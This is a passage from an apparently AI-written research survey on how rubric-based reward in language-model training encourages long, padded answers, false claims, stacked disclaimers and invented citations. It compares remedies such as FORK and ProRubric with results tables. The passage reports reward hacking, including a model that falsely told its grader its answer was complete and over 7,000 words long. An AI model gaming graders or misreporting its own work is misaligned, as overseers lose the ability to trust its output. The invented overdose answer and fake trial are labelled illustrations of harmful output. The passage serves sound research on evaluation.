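| Criteria grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
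| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum with one extra criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss of appropriateness. A sensible revision of the rubric weights didn't help either. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting items and duplicates, and turned criteria that called for needless tests into small penalties.

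The drift penalty is usually called a KL penalty. Appropriateness stayed low with the penalty at 0.01, the value Mahmoud and colleagues also used. At 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but the gain in coverage shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. The researchers conclude that the penalty helps only by stopping the model from learning. The penalty is also a poor test of the competing explanations, because a model that hardly changes will avoid damage whatever its cause.

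For the grouped version, a language model sorted each list into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. The fever rubric could have one group for comfort (the medicine and the drinks, 9 points) and one for safety (the viral cause, the warning signs and the three-day rule, 13 points). An answer missing only the warning signs would score 16 of 22 under the ordinary sum but 9 with groups. An extra claim adds points only if it completes a group, so scattered additions are worth much less. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. Asking the grader for a single mark on the whole list recovered 10.7, nearly 40%.

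With the larger Qwen3-8B, grouping the criteria again recovered about a third of the loss, and the single mark recovered more than half. In science, though, neither recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. The researchers think science criteria, which ask for steps of a derivation, are harder for a grader to judge in groups.

These experiments give good evidence that the weighted sum contributes to the loss in medicine, but they don't support the abstract's claim that the criteria are not at fault. For the last row of the table, from the same study, the researchers kept the ordinary sum and added the extra criterion from their test with edited answers, which requires an answer to keep to the user's question. That recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. Adding the same criterion to the single-mark version raised appropriateness further, from 36.7 to 44.1. So filling a gap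 in the rubric and changing the sum each helped, and doing both helped more. The comparison favours the extra criterion somewhat because its wording is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, which is why the researchers left it out of their own method.

The single mark is also an ambiguous test of the weighted sum, because the editing test suggests that its grader reacts to faults no criterion names. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the grader's own judgment rather than from removing the weighted sum. Grouping is the cleaner test because its grader still marks only what the criteria cover.

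### What follows for false claims

Appropriateness is not a measure of accuracy. None of these controls counted false claims, and their ranking could look quite different if someone did.

The overdose answer meets all five criteria of the fever rubric, so it gets full marks however one groups them. Grouping can reduce the reward for scattered claims, but it can't penalize a false claim that no criterion covers. The researchers acknowledge that grouping affects only what the criteria cover.

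Length probably matters much more for false claims than for appropriateness. If the share of claims that are false stays about constant, as it seemed to in the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the number of false claims is roughly proportional to the answer's length. Halving the response limit, which did not improve appropriateness, would then remove about 42% of the false claims. Grouping would remove only 11%, and the single mark 9%, because those answers stayed nearly as long. These estimates are rough because much of the extra text may be repetition, which adds length without adding claims, and a grader that gives a single mark might also lower the share of false claims by marking down errors it notices.

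The researchers also trained a model without reinforcement learning, by having it imitate answers from RubricHub's collection, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness score rose from 54.1 to 66.3, but its score on the MedQA exam, the study's closest measure of accuracy, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. Ordinary rubric training caused a smaller drop. Although exam questions are a poor substitute for the claims in a long answer, the result makes it risky to read gains in appropriateness as gains in accuracy.

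In the imitation run, choosing the best of six answers by rubric score did not reduce appropriateness, even though the rubrics had all their usual gaps. Hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning exploit these gaps far more than a choice among six answers does.

Ryu and colleagues tested the missing penalty more directly. They added a term to the reward that falls when sentences are false or unnecessary, so *c* is no longer zero. Answers became 2.6 times shorter than under the ordinary coverage reward and more factually correct, with similar coverage. This supports the derivation, since changing the incentive changed the behaviour. But because the term also penalizes unnecessary sentences, the gain in correctness may come partly from shorter answers.

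### What weak graders add

A careless grader increases *p*, the chance that an extra claim earns credit. *MetaRubric* measures how careless graders can be. In one of its examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

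To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers from training that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. As a control, deleting only general statements left 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the credit rate by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting general statements did. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria with these two graders, and the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell.

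Training against weak graders should therefore produce vague, padded answers. It is less clear that this training should produce false ones, since a model that gets credit for a general remark has less reason to make a specific claim that could be wrong.

Graders may also reward length itself. In one run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the shorter answers lost 2.8 points of coverage when scored by a judge from the same model family as the training grader, but 0.7 when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

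Mahmoud and colleagues varied the grader and the subject across their four main runs and kept all other settings identical. GPT-5.4's preference for the base model on factual correctness grew more steeply with the weak grader, so a poor grader makes the problem worse. But the preference also appeared with the strong grader, so grader error is not the whole explanation.

### Saying more or making things up

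A model can make more false claims because it makes more claims, each about as reliable as before. It can also invent content to meet a criterion it can't meet truthfully. If rubrics often require "at least three symptoms" and the grader only counts the items, a model that can correctly name only two has an incentive to make up a third. The model never sees the rubric during training, but over thousands of prompts it could learn that complete lists and exact figures tend to earn credit. For a separate measurement, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the criteria and told it to remain truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood. The training reward contains no equivalent of that instruction.

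If the model were inventing claims to meet criteria, a larger share of its claims would be false, particularly in answers that meet more criteria asking for lists or specific statements. Mahmoud and colleagues found no sign of this. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between the share of false claims and the marks was −0.042 for criteria that ask for several items and −0.008 for criteria that ask for specific statements. It was slightly positive, 0.087, for criteria that only ask for a topic, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. This is evidence that the model mostly wrote more rather than making things up. It does not rule out invention, because a few made-up items would barely change the share of false claims among dozens of ordinary ones, and the models that checked the claims may have marked some invented ones as true.

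The strongest evidence that training can reward false claims comes from Wang and colleagues, whose model learned to tell the grader that its answers were complete. The physics answer falsely claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, which helped it earn full marks. In another run, the model wrote outlines of answers and got credit without supplying the content. These false claims were about the answers themselves, though, not about physics. The credit also depended on grading errors, so a more careful grader would have refused it.

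Wang and colleagues' comparison also shows that the incentive alone doesn't determine the result. Their two models had the same grader and the same kind of reward, but only one often made such claims. The researchers suspect that this model picked up the habit from the answers it had first learned to imitate, and that the reward then strengthened it. If so, a model's behavior before rubric training matters as much as the reward, and two laboratories could use the same rubrics and get different kinds of false claims.

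Reinforcement learning may also encourage false claims without any rubric. *From Refuse to Richness* cites a reported "hallucination tax" from this kind of training and notes that recent reasoning models can hallucinate more than other models even as they become more accurate on tasks. None of the rubric studies trained a comparison model on an unrelated reward and counted its false claims, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to rubrics rather than reinforcement learning in general.

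### How firm each step is

If a reward adds up the criteria an answer meets, it follows that extra claims are rewarded when no criterion covers their errors. The evidence that extra text raises the reward in practice is experimental, because the researchers altered the answers themselves. The link between higher coverage and more false claims is a correlation from one training run, but simple arithmetic supports it. If 10% of claims are false, more claims mean more false ones.

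There are more interventions on the training itself, but most of them, the controls on length, weights, drift and grouping, measured appropriateness. Only Mahmoud and colleagues, who changed the grader, and Ryu and colleagues, who changed the rewards, reported on factual correctness. Neither study distinguishes a model that became less truthful from one that wrote more, and the evidence for invented medical or scientific content still consists of single examples.

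## Do unsafe advice and invented citations follow the same pattern?

Unsafe advice seems to partly follow the pattern of false claims. In the medical run with the strong grader, the trained model gave many more warnings than the base model and also broke more of the rubric's prohibitions, but nobody counted its dangerous recommendations. There is less evidence on invented citations, which researchers have measured in commercial research systems but not in the main studies of rubric training.

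### More warnings and more broken prohibitions

An answer can contain both a warning and a dangerous recommendation, and a rubric usually scores them separately. Suppose the fever rubric had a sixth criterion, worth 3 points, for advising the mother to ask a doctor or pharmacist before giving any medicine. The overdose answer would score 25 of 25 if it included that advice, while the sound answer would score 22 of 25 (0.88) without it, so training would favour the overdose answer.

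The warning might still help, because a pharmacist would notice the dose. But the mother already has a dose and probably a bottle of paracetamol. If the same warning ends every answer, it gives her no reason to doubt this one.

The overdose lowers the score only if the rubric has a constraint that covers the paracetamol dose, which one forbidding aspirin would not. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often their model met both kinds of criteria before and after training. The last column gives each change multiplied by the category's share of the weight, which is roughly how far it moved the score on a 100-point scale.

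| Test set and criteria | Share of weight | Base model | Trained model | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| RubricHub, constraints | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| HealthBench, safety disclaimers | 18.6% | 45.4% | 56.2% | +2.0 |
| HealthBench, constraints | 14.7% | 73.9% | 69.4% | −0.7 |

On RubricHub, the extra warnings raised the score about nine times as much as the broken constraints lowered it. Disclaimers carry 8.4% of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the model's 13.5-point gain. These points are easy to earn because one sentence about seeing a doctor suits almost any medical question. On HealthBench, the ratio is about three to one, partly because physicians gave constraints more weight.

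Among answers to the same question, longer ones also tended to meet more disclaimer criteria (a correlation of 0.421, the highest of any category) and slightly fewer constraints (−0.087). The constraint result fits the idea that a longer answer is more likely to include something forbidden, but the correlation is weak.

Some constraints concern safety, while others forbid things like inventing a programme's eligibility criteria, so the fall in constraints is not a count of dangerous recommendations. The fall appeared on both test sets, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of questions, but both sets of answers came from a single training run.

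The judges who rated the answers without a rubric saw almost no change in safety. They used a single scale from "dangerous advice, missing critical warnings" to "appropriate caveats, no harmful guidance", so an answer that added both caveats and a harmful recommendation could keep the same rating. In direct comparisons of safety, GPT-5.4 came to prefer the base model's answers more often than not in all four main runs, and the decline was steeper with the weak grader. Safety probably got somewhat worse.

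Some criteria directly reward risky advice. When revising the weights of its medical rubrics, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* classed 2.6% of the criteria as calling for needless tests, a little under one per rubric. It classed 13.5% as critical, fewer than the duplicates (11.3%) and formatting items (7.2%) combined.

### "My baby has a fever"

The clearest published case of unsafe advice contains no dangerous recommendation, as far as the marks show. A user in HealthBench writes "My baby has a fever" and nothing else. What the parent should do depends heavily on the baby's age. Under three months, a temperature of 38 °C or more calls for urgent medical assessment, while an older baby who is alert and drinking can usually stay at home. Here is an invented reply of about 200 characters that deals with this:

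> How old is your baby? If he is under three months old, or if he is floppy, hard to wake or struggling to breathe, he needs medical help now. Otherwise, what is his temperature, and how much is he drinking?

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model's reply met neither of the two physician-written criteria. It has 10,890 characters, or about 1,800 words, and takes seven or eight minutes to read.

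The criterion against a wordy emergency referral also requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency and without being overly alarmist. An answer fails if it breaks any of these conditions, so the mark does not show which one this answer broke, although the study attributes the failure to wordiness. The other criterion requires the answer to ask for the missing details or cover each likely case, and 1,800 words is plenty of room to do that. The answer either omitted this guidance or scattered it so widely that the judge did not recognize it.

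The short reply above would probably meet both criteria. But on a rubric like the one for the four-year-old, it would earn only 6 of 22 points (0.27), for listing three warning signs, because it does not mention viral infections, paracetamol, drinks or the three-day rule. Rubric training on prompts like these would therefore make a model less likely to ask a short question about the baby's age and more likely to write a long survey of fever.

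A much longer reply can also pass. A model trained on the same prompts with a modified reward met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

This is one example, chosen by the researchers, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged it. On HealthBench's criteria about emergency referrals, this judge agreed with physicians as well as the average physician did (both scored 0.65). On criteria about asking for missing context, it scored 0.61 and the physicians 0.64. These scores are modest, so a physician could reasonably disagree with either of the judge's marks. The average fall in appropriateness is much firmer evidence. This case mainly helps to explain what that fall means for a parent.

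In another published answer by a trained model, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or well over a minute of reading. A criterion such as "tells the user to call emergency services" is met wherever the instruction appears, and the reward doesn't account for its position. In the rubric for the patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and repeating the patient's statement that the pain began after the accident earns 8.

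Unlike the overdose, this kind of unsafe advice can contain only sensible recommendations and still delay a parent who needs to leave the house.

### Why an invented study can earn credit

The overdose answer cites a trial that never took place. If the fever rubric offered 3 points for supporting the advice with evidence, the invented trial would probably earn them. The sound answer cites nothing, so it would again score 0.88 against the overdose answer's 1.0.

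Strictly speaking, a trial that does not exist is not evidence, so a grader that marks the criterion as met has made an error. But a grader without a search tool can hardly avoid this error. Although it may recognize a famous trial from memory, it cannot conclude that an unfamiliar one is fake, because thousands of real trials are just as unfamiliar.

Invented references also look convincing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. Of these, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up, often with real authors' names on nonexistent titles.

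### How research systems and benchmarks treat citations

Deep research systems are language models that search the web in several steps and then write a long report with citations. Some researchers reward citations separately from the rubric when they train these systems. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a rubric score and three additional rewards, including one for citations that support the accompanying claims.

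The model cites passages that its search tools returned, which makes an invented source easier to detect. A program can compare a cited passage with the search results, but it would have to look up a reference written from memory. Checking whether the passage supports the claim still requires a person or a model to read both.

A model can exploit a reward for citation precision, here meaning the share of citations that support their claims, by copying retrieved text word for word and citing it. Each claim is then fully supported, but the report is only a collection of extracts. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of behaviour their system can suppress with negative criteria, which a language model writes during training after looking at the latest answers.

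One model's score on a benchmark of scientific literature questions rose from 72.3 before reinforcement learning to 88.3 after it. The benchmark measures citation precision and recall, among other things, and the earlier open research models in the comparison scored zero on citations because they gave none. The rise shows that a model trained on rubrics can also cite well when a separate reward covers citations, but it doesn't show how much of the 16-point gain came from better citations.

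Other benchmarks count citations inside the rubric, so their total scores can't show how many of a report's sources exist. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA as having 21,400 questions from 75 research fields, with about 7.5 criteria each. Some criteria come from published surveys, some from a model's own knowledge, and some check citations. The score is the proportion of criteria met, so a report that fails one citation criterion can still score about 87%. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) uses more than 2,500 expert-written criteria on factual grounding, reasoning and clarity. Leading agents met fewer than 68% of them on average, mainly because they missed implied context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved.

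*Rubric Dropout* does separate the types. It trained models on science rubrics and tested them on 368 ResearchQA questions. The table gives the share of criteria that the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked as met after 600 training steps.

| Type of criterion | 8B model | 8B model, about half of the criteria hidden at each step | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 59.5% | 63.4% | 47.9% |
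| Limitation | 52.4% | 64.8% | 51.0% |
| Impact | 48.9% | 58.0% | 41.2% |
| Comparison | 41.9% | 55.9% | 35.5% |
| Other | 50.9% | 55.5% | 41.1% |
| Citation | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The trained models met almost none of the citation criteria, whichever version of the reward they had. An answer fails such a criterion if it cites nothing, cites the wrong work or cites a work that does not exist. The study does not separate these cases, so the result does not show that the models invented references. The study also reports the rate at only one point in time, so it may have been just as low before training.

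The study does not report how often the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the citation criteria, but a rough count suggests that it often did. Two of the 4B runs had citation pass rates of 0.3% and 0.8% on the same questions. If these are simple shares of the criteria, there must have been at least 350 citation criteria. In the ordinary 4B run, GPT-4o-mini rejected only 7.8% of some 2,700 criteria, or about 210. Even if every rejection had been a citation criterion, it would have accepted at least 140 of them, while the stronger judge accepted about one. GPT-4o-mini may have rewarded vague phrases such as "recent studies show" in some of these cases and invented references in others.

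### Invented links in commercial systems

The best recent measurements come from products, which differ from the small models in the rubric experiments. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to 100 research questions. A program requested each linked page and, if it did not load, searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. A dead link counted as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not.

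By this measure, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its links. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of theirs, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that answered after a simpler search. But Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems. Two agents are too few to tell much about agents in general.

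As with false claims, the number of links per report matters as well as the rate of invented ones. Google's agent gave 113 links per question on average, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented links. OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which one or two would be invented. A reader who checks three links in either report could easily find that all of them work.

Rao and colleagues ran a second test on newer models, with questions from 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not load, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links to real pages that have since disappeared. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

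The archive test can misclassify both real and invented addresses. A real page that the archive never recorded and that later went offline counts as invented. An invented address can count as live if the website redirects unknown addresses to its home page. More importantly, a working link is only a weak sign of a good citation, since the page may not support the claim. The study left invented quotations and bibliographic details for later work.

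Dead links were fairly easy to remove. When three of the models could call a link checker and revise their answers, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it or asked for payment. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the checker but then proposed the same bad links again, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. A small model in rubric training might have the same trouble.

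None of these figures measures the effect of rubric training. Mahmoud and colleagues, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Rubric Dropout* do not report how the number of invented references changes during training. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study counted invented references as factual errors, so any increase would be part of the fall in factual correctness, but the study gives no separate figure. Its model also answered without a search tool, which makes it more like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the early literature-review test than a commercial research agent, so its rate of invented references could be well above 13%.

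### What a program can check and what needs an expert

Checking for invented citations is easier to automate than checking for unsafe advice. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* mentions a study that used the publication database CrossRef to check 3,451 references from four models. A program can sometimes do the final comparison for unsafe advice, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide what it should compare.

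| Error | What can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a page that never existed | A program that requests the page and searches an archive | Websites that block programs; gaps in the archive |
| Invented paper | A program that searches a publication database | Works that the database lacks |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A language model that reads the source, or an expert | Subtle misreadings |
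| Dose above the safe limit | A program that compares the dose with a limit | An expert has to supply the limit for this patient |
| Unwarranted test or treatment | An expert | Experts may disagree |
| Urgent advice that comes too late | A program can measure its position | An expert has to decide whether the case is urgent |

Rubric authors should pair each criterion for a warning with a constraint on the recommendation that makes the warning necessary. The fever rubric, for example, should include a maximum dose alongside advice to ask a pharmacist, and give the maximum dose more weight. A generic disclaimer deserves little weight because a model can add one to every answer, regardless of the patient.

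When a case calls for urgent advice, the rubric needs a criterion for where that advice appears, for example that the answer says in its first two sentences when to seek emergency care. Rubric writers should add this criterion only for such cases. If every rubric had one, a model could learn to open every answer with an emergency warning, causing the kind of needless alarm that the physicians' criterion for the baby's fever penalizes.

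A criterion that rewards evidence is risky unless a program looks up the sources, because an invented reference otherwise earns as much credit as a real one. If there is no lookup, the rubric's author may do better to leave the criterion out. A program can check which references exist, and the grader can then judge whether they support the claims. Answers still need some credit for citing sources where the question calls for them, because an answer without citations is never penalized for false ones.

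## How can a reward make errors outside the rubric count?

A criterion that states the maximum dose would catch the overdose, but only if someone thought to include it beforehand. To make unforeseen errors count, some researchers ask the grader to judge everything in an answer, whether or not a criterion mentions it. Others keep the list and try to find the missing criteria, or cancel more of the reward when they find an error. A few popular remedies, including length penalties, don't lower the reward for false claims.

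### Scoring every sentence

Ryu and colleagues' reward, FORK, combines rubric coverage (recall) with precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and true.

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, discarding greetings, headings and transitions. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, as in ordinary rubric training. It then looks at the criteria it marked as met and identifies the units that earned each one. Every such criterion has one credit, which its units share equally. If three sentences each supply one of three warning signs, each gets a third. A unit's total credit is

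$$c_i = \sum_{j} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

where *m* is 1 if unit *i* helped to meet criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *K* is the number of units that helped to meet that criterion. Criteria that no unit helped to meet drop out of the sum.

Next, the grader chooses a threshold for the answer. A unit counts as necessary (*N* = 1) if its credit reaches that threshold. The prompt tells the grader to choose a low threshold when the question calls for a list, because a list can reasonably spread a criterion over many sentences. In the same step, the grader strikes out units that repeat an earlier one.

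The grader judges truth in a separate call. It labels each unit correct, incorrect, uncertain or, if the unit asserts nothing, not applicable. One false claim makes the whole unit incorrect, and so does advice that is unsafe in the situation the user describes. Only a correct unit gets *C* = 1. For an answer with *n* units, precision and the reward are

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i \qquad\qquad r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

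where *R* is recall. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean, and values of β above 1 give recall more weight.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For example, an answer consisting of one true, necessary sentence that covers a tenth of the rubric has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average of these is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the ordinary average, the model learned to say less, and recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2% while precision rose by just 2.1 points.

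### A ten-sentence answer

Here is a longer version of the overdose answer to the mother whose son has a fever, shortened sentence by sentence. The threshold is 0.30.

| Sentence | Criterion it helps to meet | Credit | Necessary | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fever is probably viral and harmless in itself | Viral cause | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2. Offer him drinks often | Drinks | 0.5 | yes | yes |
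| 3. Give him 1,000 mg of paracetamol every four hours | Names a medicine | 1 | yes | **no** |
| 4. A 2019 trial found that this dose ends a fever sooner | none | 0 | no | **no** |
| 5. Get urgent help if he is hard to wake | Warning signs | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| 6. Get urgent help if he struggles to breathe | Warning signs | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| 7. Get urgent help if a rash does not fade under a glass | Warning signs | 0.33 | yes | yes |
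| 8. See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days | Three-day rule | 1 | yes | yes |
| 9. A few sips every ten minutes are enough | Drinks | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 10. Fevers are common at his age | none | 0 | no | yes |

Seven of the ten sentences are necessary and true, so precision is 0.7. The answer meets all five criteria, so recall is 1. With β = 1 the reward is 0.82, whereas ordinary coverage gives 1.0. Correcting the dose would raise the reward to 0.89, and also deleting the sentence about the trial would raise it to 0.94.

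FORK would penalize the invented trial equally if it were real. No criterion requires it, so it already fails the necessity test, and failing the truth check as well adds no penalty. The truth check therefore changes the reward only for sentences needed for rubric credit, like the one about paracetamol. FORK penalizes every other false claim as padding, which discourages such claims but gives the model no reason to prefer a true aside to a false one.

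FORK also doesn't weight errors by severity. The overdose lowers the reward no more than a false remark in any other necessary sentence would, and in an answer with 50 sentences it would lower precision by only 0.02. A safe version of the answer, with the right dose and no trial but without the three warning signs, has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 16/22, so its reward is 0.78. The overdose answer still scores higher, although by much less than under ordinary coverage (1.0 against 0.73).

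The reward depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.40, the three sentences with the warning signs would no longer count as necessary, and the reward would drop from 0.82 to 0.57.

### What happened in training

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with FORK and several alternatives. GPT-5.4 did the evaluation. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

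| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate | Factual correctness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | | 4.90 |
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 3.77 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 3.76 |
| Heavier weights on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | not reported |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 4.05 |
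| Preference over the base model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | not reported |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 4.81 |

FORK raised the win rate from 3.1% to 68.0% but lowered recall by 3.2 points. Setting β to 1.25 restored recall to 35.8%, with a precision of 49.0%, and the answers were about half as long as those from ordinary training. On HealthBench, the win rate was 74.1% with FORK and 7.1% with ordinary coverage.

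The factual correctness rating is the most relevant column, and FORK only brings it back to about where it was before training. The rating is based on the number of errors, and the answers are 45% longer than the base model's, so the share of false claims probably fell. But a mother who reads the whole answer still encounters about as many errors as she would in the base model's answer, although she gets more of what the rubric asks for.

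Safety improved more clearly, from 5.46 for the base model to 6.06. Ryu and colleagues call this interesting because their method does not train for safety. But their correctness prompt tells the grader to fail unsafe advice, and that instruction may have directly caused part of the gain.

It is hard to tell how much the truth check contributed, because none of the reported variants drops it while keeping the necessity test. The improvement could come largely from shorter answers. In one variant without the credits, the grader answered only whether each sentence was necessary and whether it was true. The win rate was 44.0%, so judging necessity well matters a lot. To test the credits separately, the researchers took 40 base-model answers with 723 units and deleted the units that looked least necessary first. When they used the credits to choose which units to delete, recall hardly fell until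 40% of the units were gone. When they used the simpler questions, it fell gradually from the start.

Results in science were weaker but in the same direction. With β = 1.25, the win rate rose from 38.6% under ordinary coverage to 61.5%. On ResearchQA it rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but recall fell from 64.4% to 58.9%, a larger drop than in medicine. Scholarly questions often need broad answers, and some of the sentences that FORK removed were evidently useful.

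### A grader that works from memory

The grader checks truth without reference documents or a search tool, and even the best of the five candidate graders agreed only moderately well with stronger models about which sentences were false.

The "uncertain" label helps with invented sources. The prompt reserves it for claims the grader can't confirm, such as a very specific figure, a niche study or a named source, so the grader doesn't have to prove that the 2019 trial is fake. But a real trial that the grader has never heard of would get the same label, and under the strict definition of *C* both would fail. Training with this reward would therefore favor citing famous studies or none.

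False claims that the grader marks as true are a worse problem, because they get full credit. Training tends to produce more of the claims a grader gets wrong, as it did when a weak grader's mistakes became more frequent over a run. The test used to choose the grader included only base-model answers, so it can't measure how often this happens.

Earlier rewards of this type avoided the difficulty by using tasks that come with a source. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri et al., 2025) trained models to write clinical notes from a conversation. According to Ryu and colleagues, the reward combined the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports with the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes. An unsupported claim lowers the score, and the grader can detect it without medical knowledge. The mother's question comes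 with no such transcript, but a training system could retrieve paediatric guidelines and check each sentence against them. This would require a search for every answer.

Even without a search, FORK needs at least five calls per answer to split the answer, mark the criteria, match units to them, set the threshold and judge truth, while ordinary training can manage with one. With 12,519 prompts, 16 answers each and three passes through the data, that is about three million calls instead of 600,000.

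### Why a general criterion does so little

Adding two general criteria to the rubric, one on necessity and one on correctness, would take much less compute than FORK, but the win rate was only 4.3%, probably because an answer can lose the points for a yes-or-no criterion only once. Suppose the fever rubric has an extra correctness criterion worth 3 points, the grader notices every error, and a 20-sentence answer meets the other five criteria. For FORK, suppose every sentence is necessary.

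| False sentences | Reward with the extra criterion | FORK reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The extra criterion penalizes the first error four or five times as heavily as FORK does, but it adds no penalty for later errors. A model gains from cutting five errors to four only if the reward keeps falling with each additional error.

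Giving more weight to the criteria that forbid something doesn't change this. In another run, the grader raised those weights and was allowed to set them several times above the highest weight in the list. This resembles the reweighting experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues left to future work. Precision ended slightly lower than under ordinary coverage, and the win rate reached only 8.5%. The test is imperfect because the grader chose the new weights after reading each answer, so two answers to the same question could be scored with different weights.

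### Comparing whole answers

A grader can also judge the answer as a whole. Ryu and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 if the grader preferred its answer to the base model's, 0 if it preferred the base model's, and 0.5 for a tie. The grader saw the rubric and also rated correctness and necessity, so it could mark an answer down for the overdose even if no criterion covered it.

This method came close to FORK, with a win rate of 65.4% and answers of similar length. Recall was much lower (27.5%), so the model learned less of what the rubric required. The comparison also slightly favors the method, because beating the base model's answer was both the training reward and the test. Like any overall verdict, it doesn't show which sentence made an answer lose. But it needs only one prompt per answer, and a team that cares more about avoiding harm than covering every rubric item could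 reasonably start with it.

### Groups that a single fault can void

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which builds on the grouped criteria that recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The groups follow the steps of a clinical decision, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a paragraph about what a good answer achieves. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group however good the rest is. The training grader gives each group one verdict, weighted by the sum of its criteria's weights.

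Suppose the fever rubric has a comfort group worth 9 points, with a clause against any dose unsafe for a child of this weight, and a safety group worth 13. The overdose answer loses all 9 points and scores 13/22, or 0.59. Under ordinary coverage, meeting other criteria could make up for a penalty, but here nothing else in the comfort group can restore the 9 points. This works only if the clause covers the fault. The model writes the clause before seeing any answer, and if the clause mentioned only aspirin, the overdose answer would keep full marks.

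Edits to answers from an untrained model show the effect of the clauses. Inserting an unwarranted high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points out of 100. The same edit lowered the reward by 1.4 points when the criteria were only grouped, and by 5.8 points with ProRubric.

The training results are more modest. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. Appropriateness again means the score on the physicians' standard HealthBench criteria, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge.

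| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with one extra criterion on staying in scope | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| ProRubric with a drift penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

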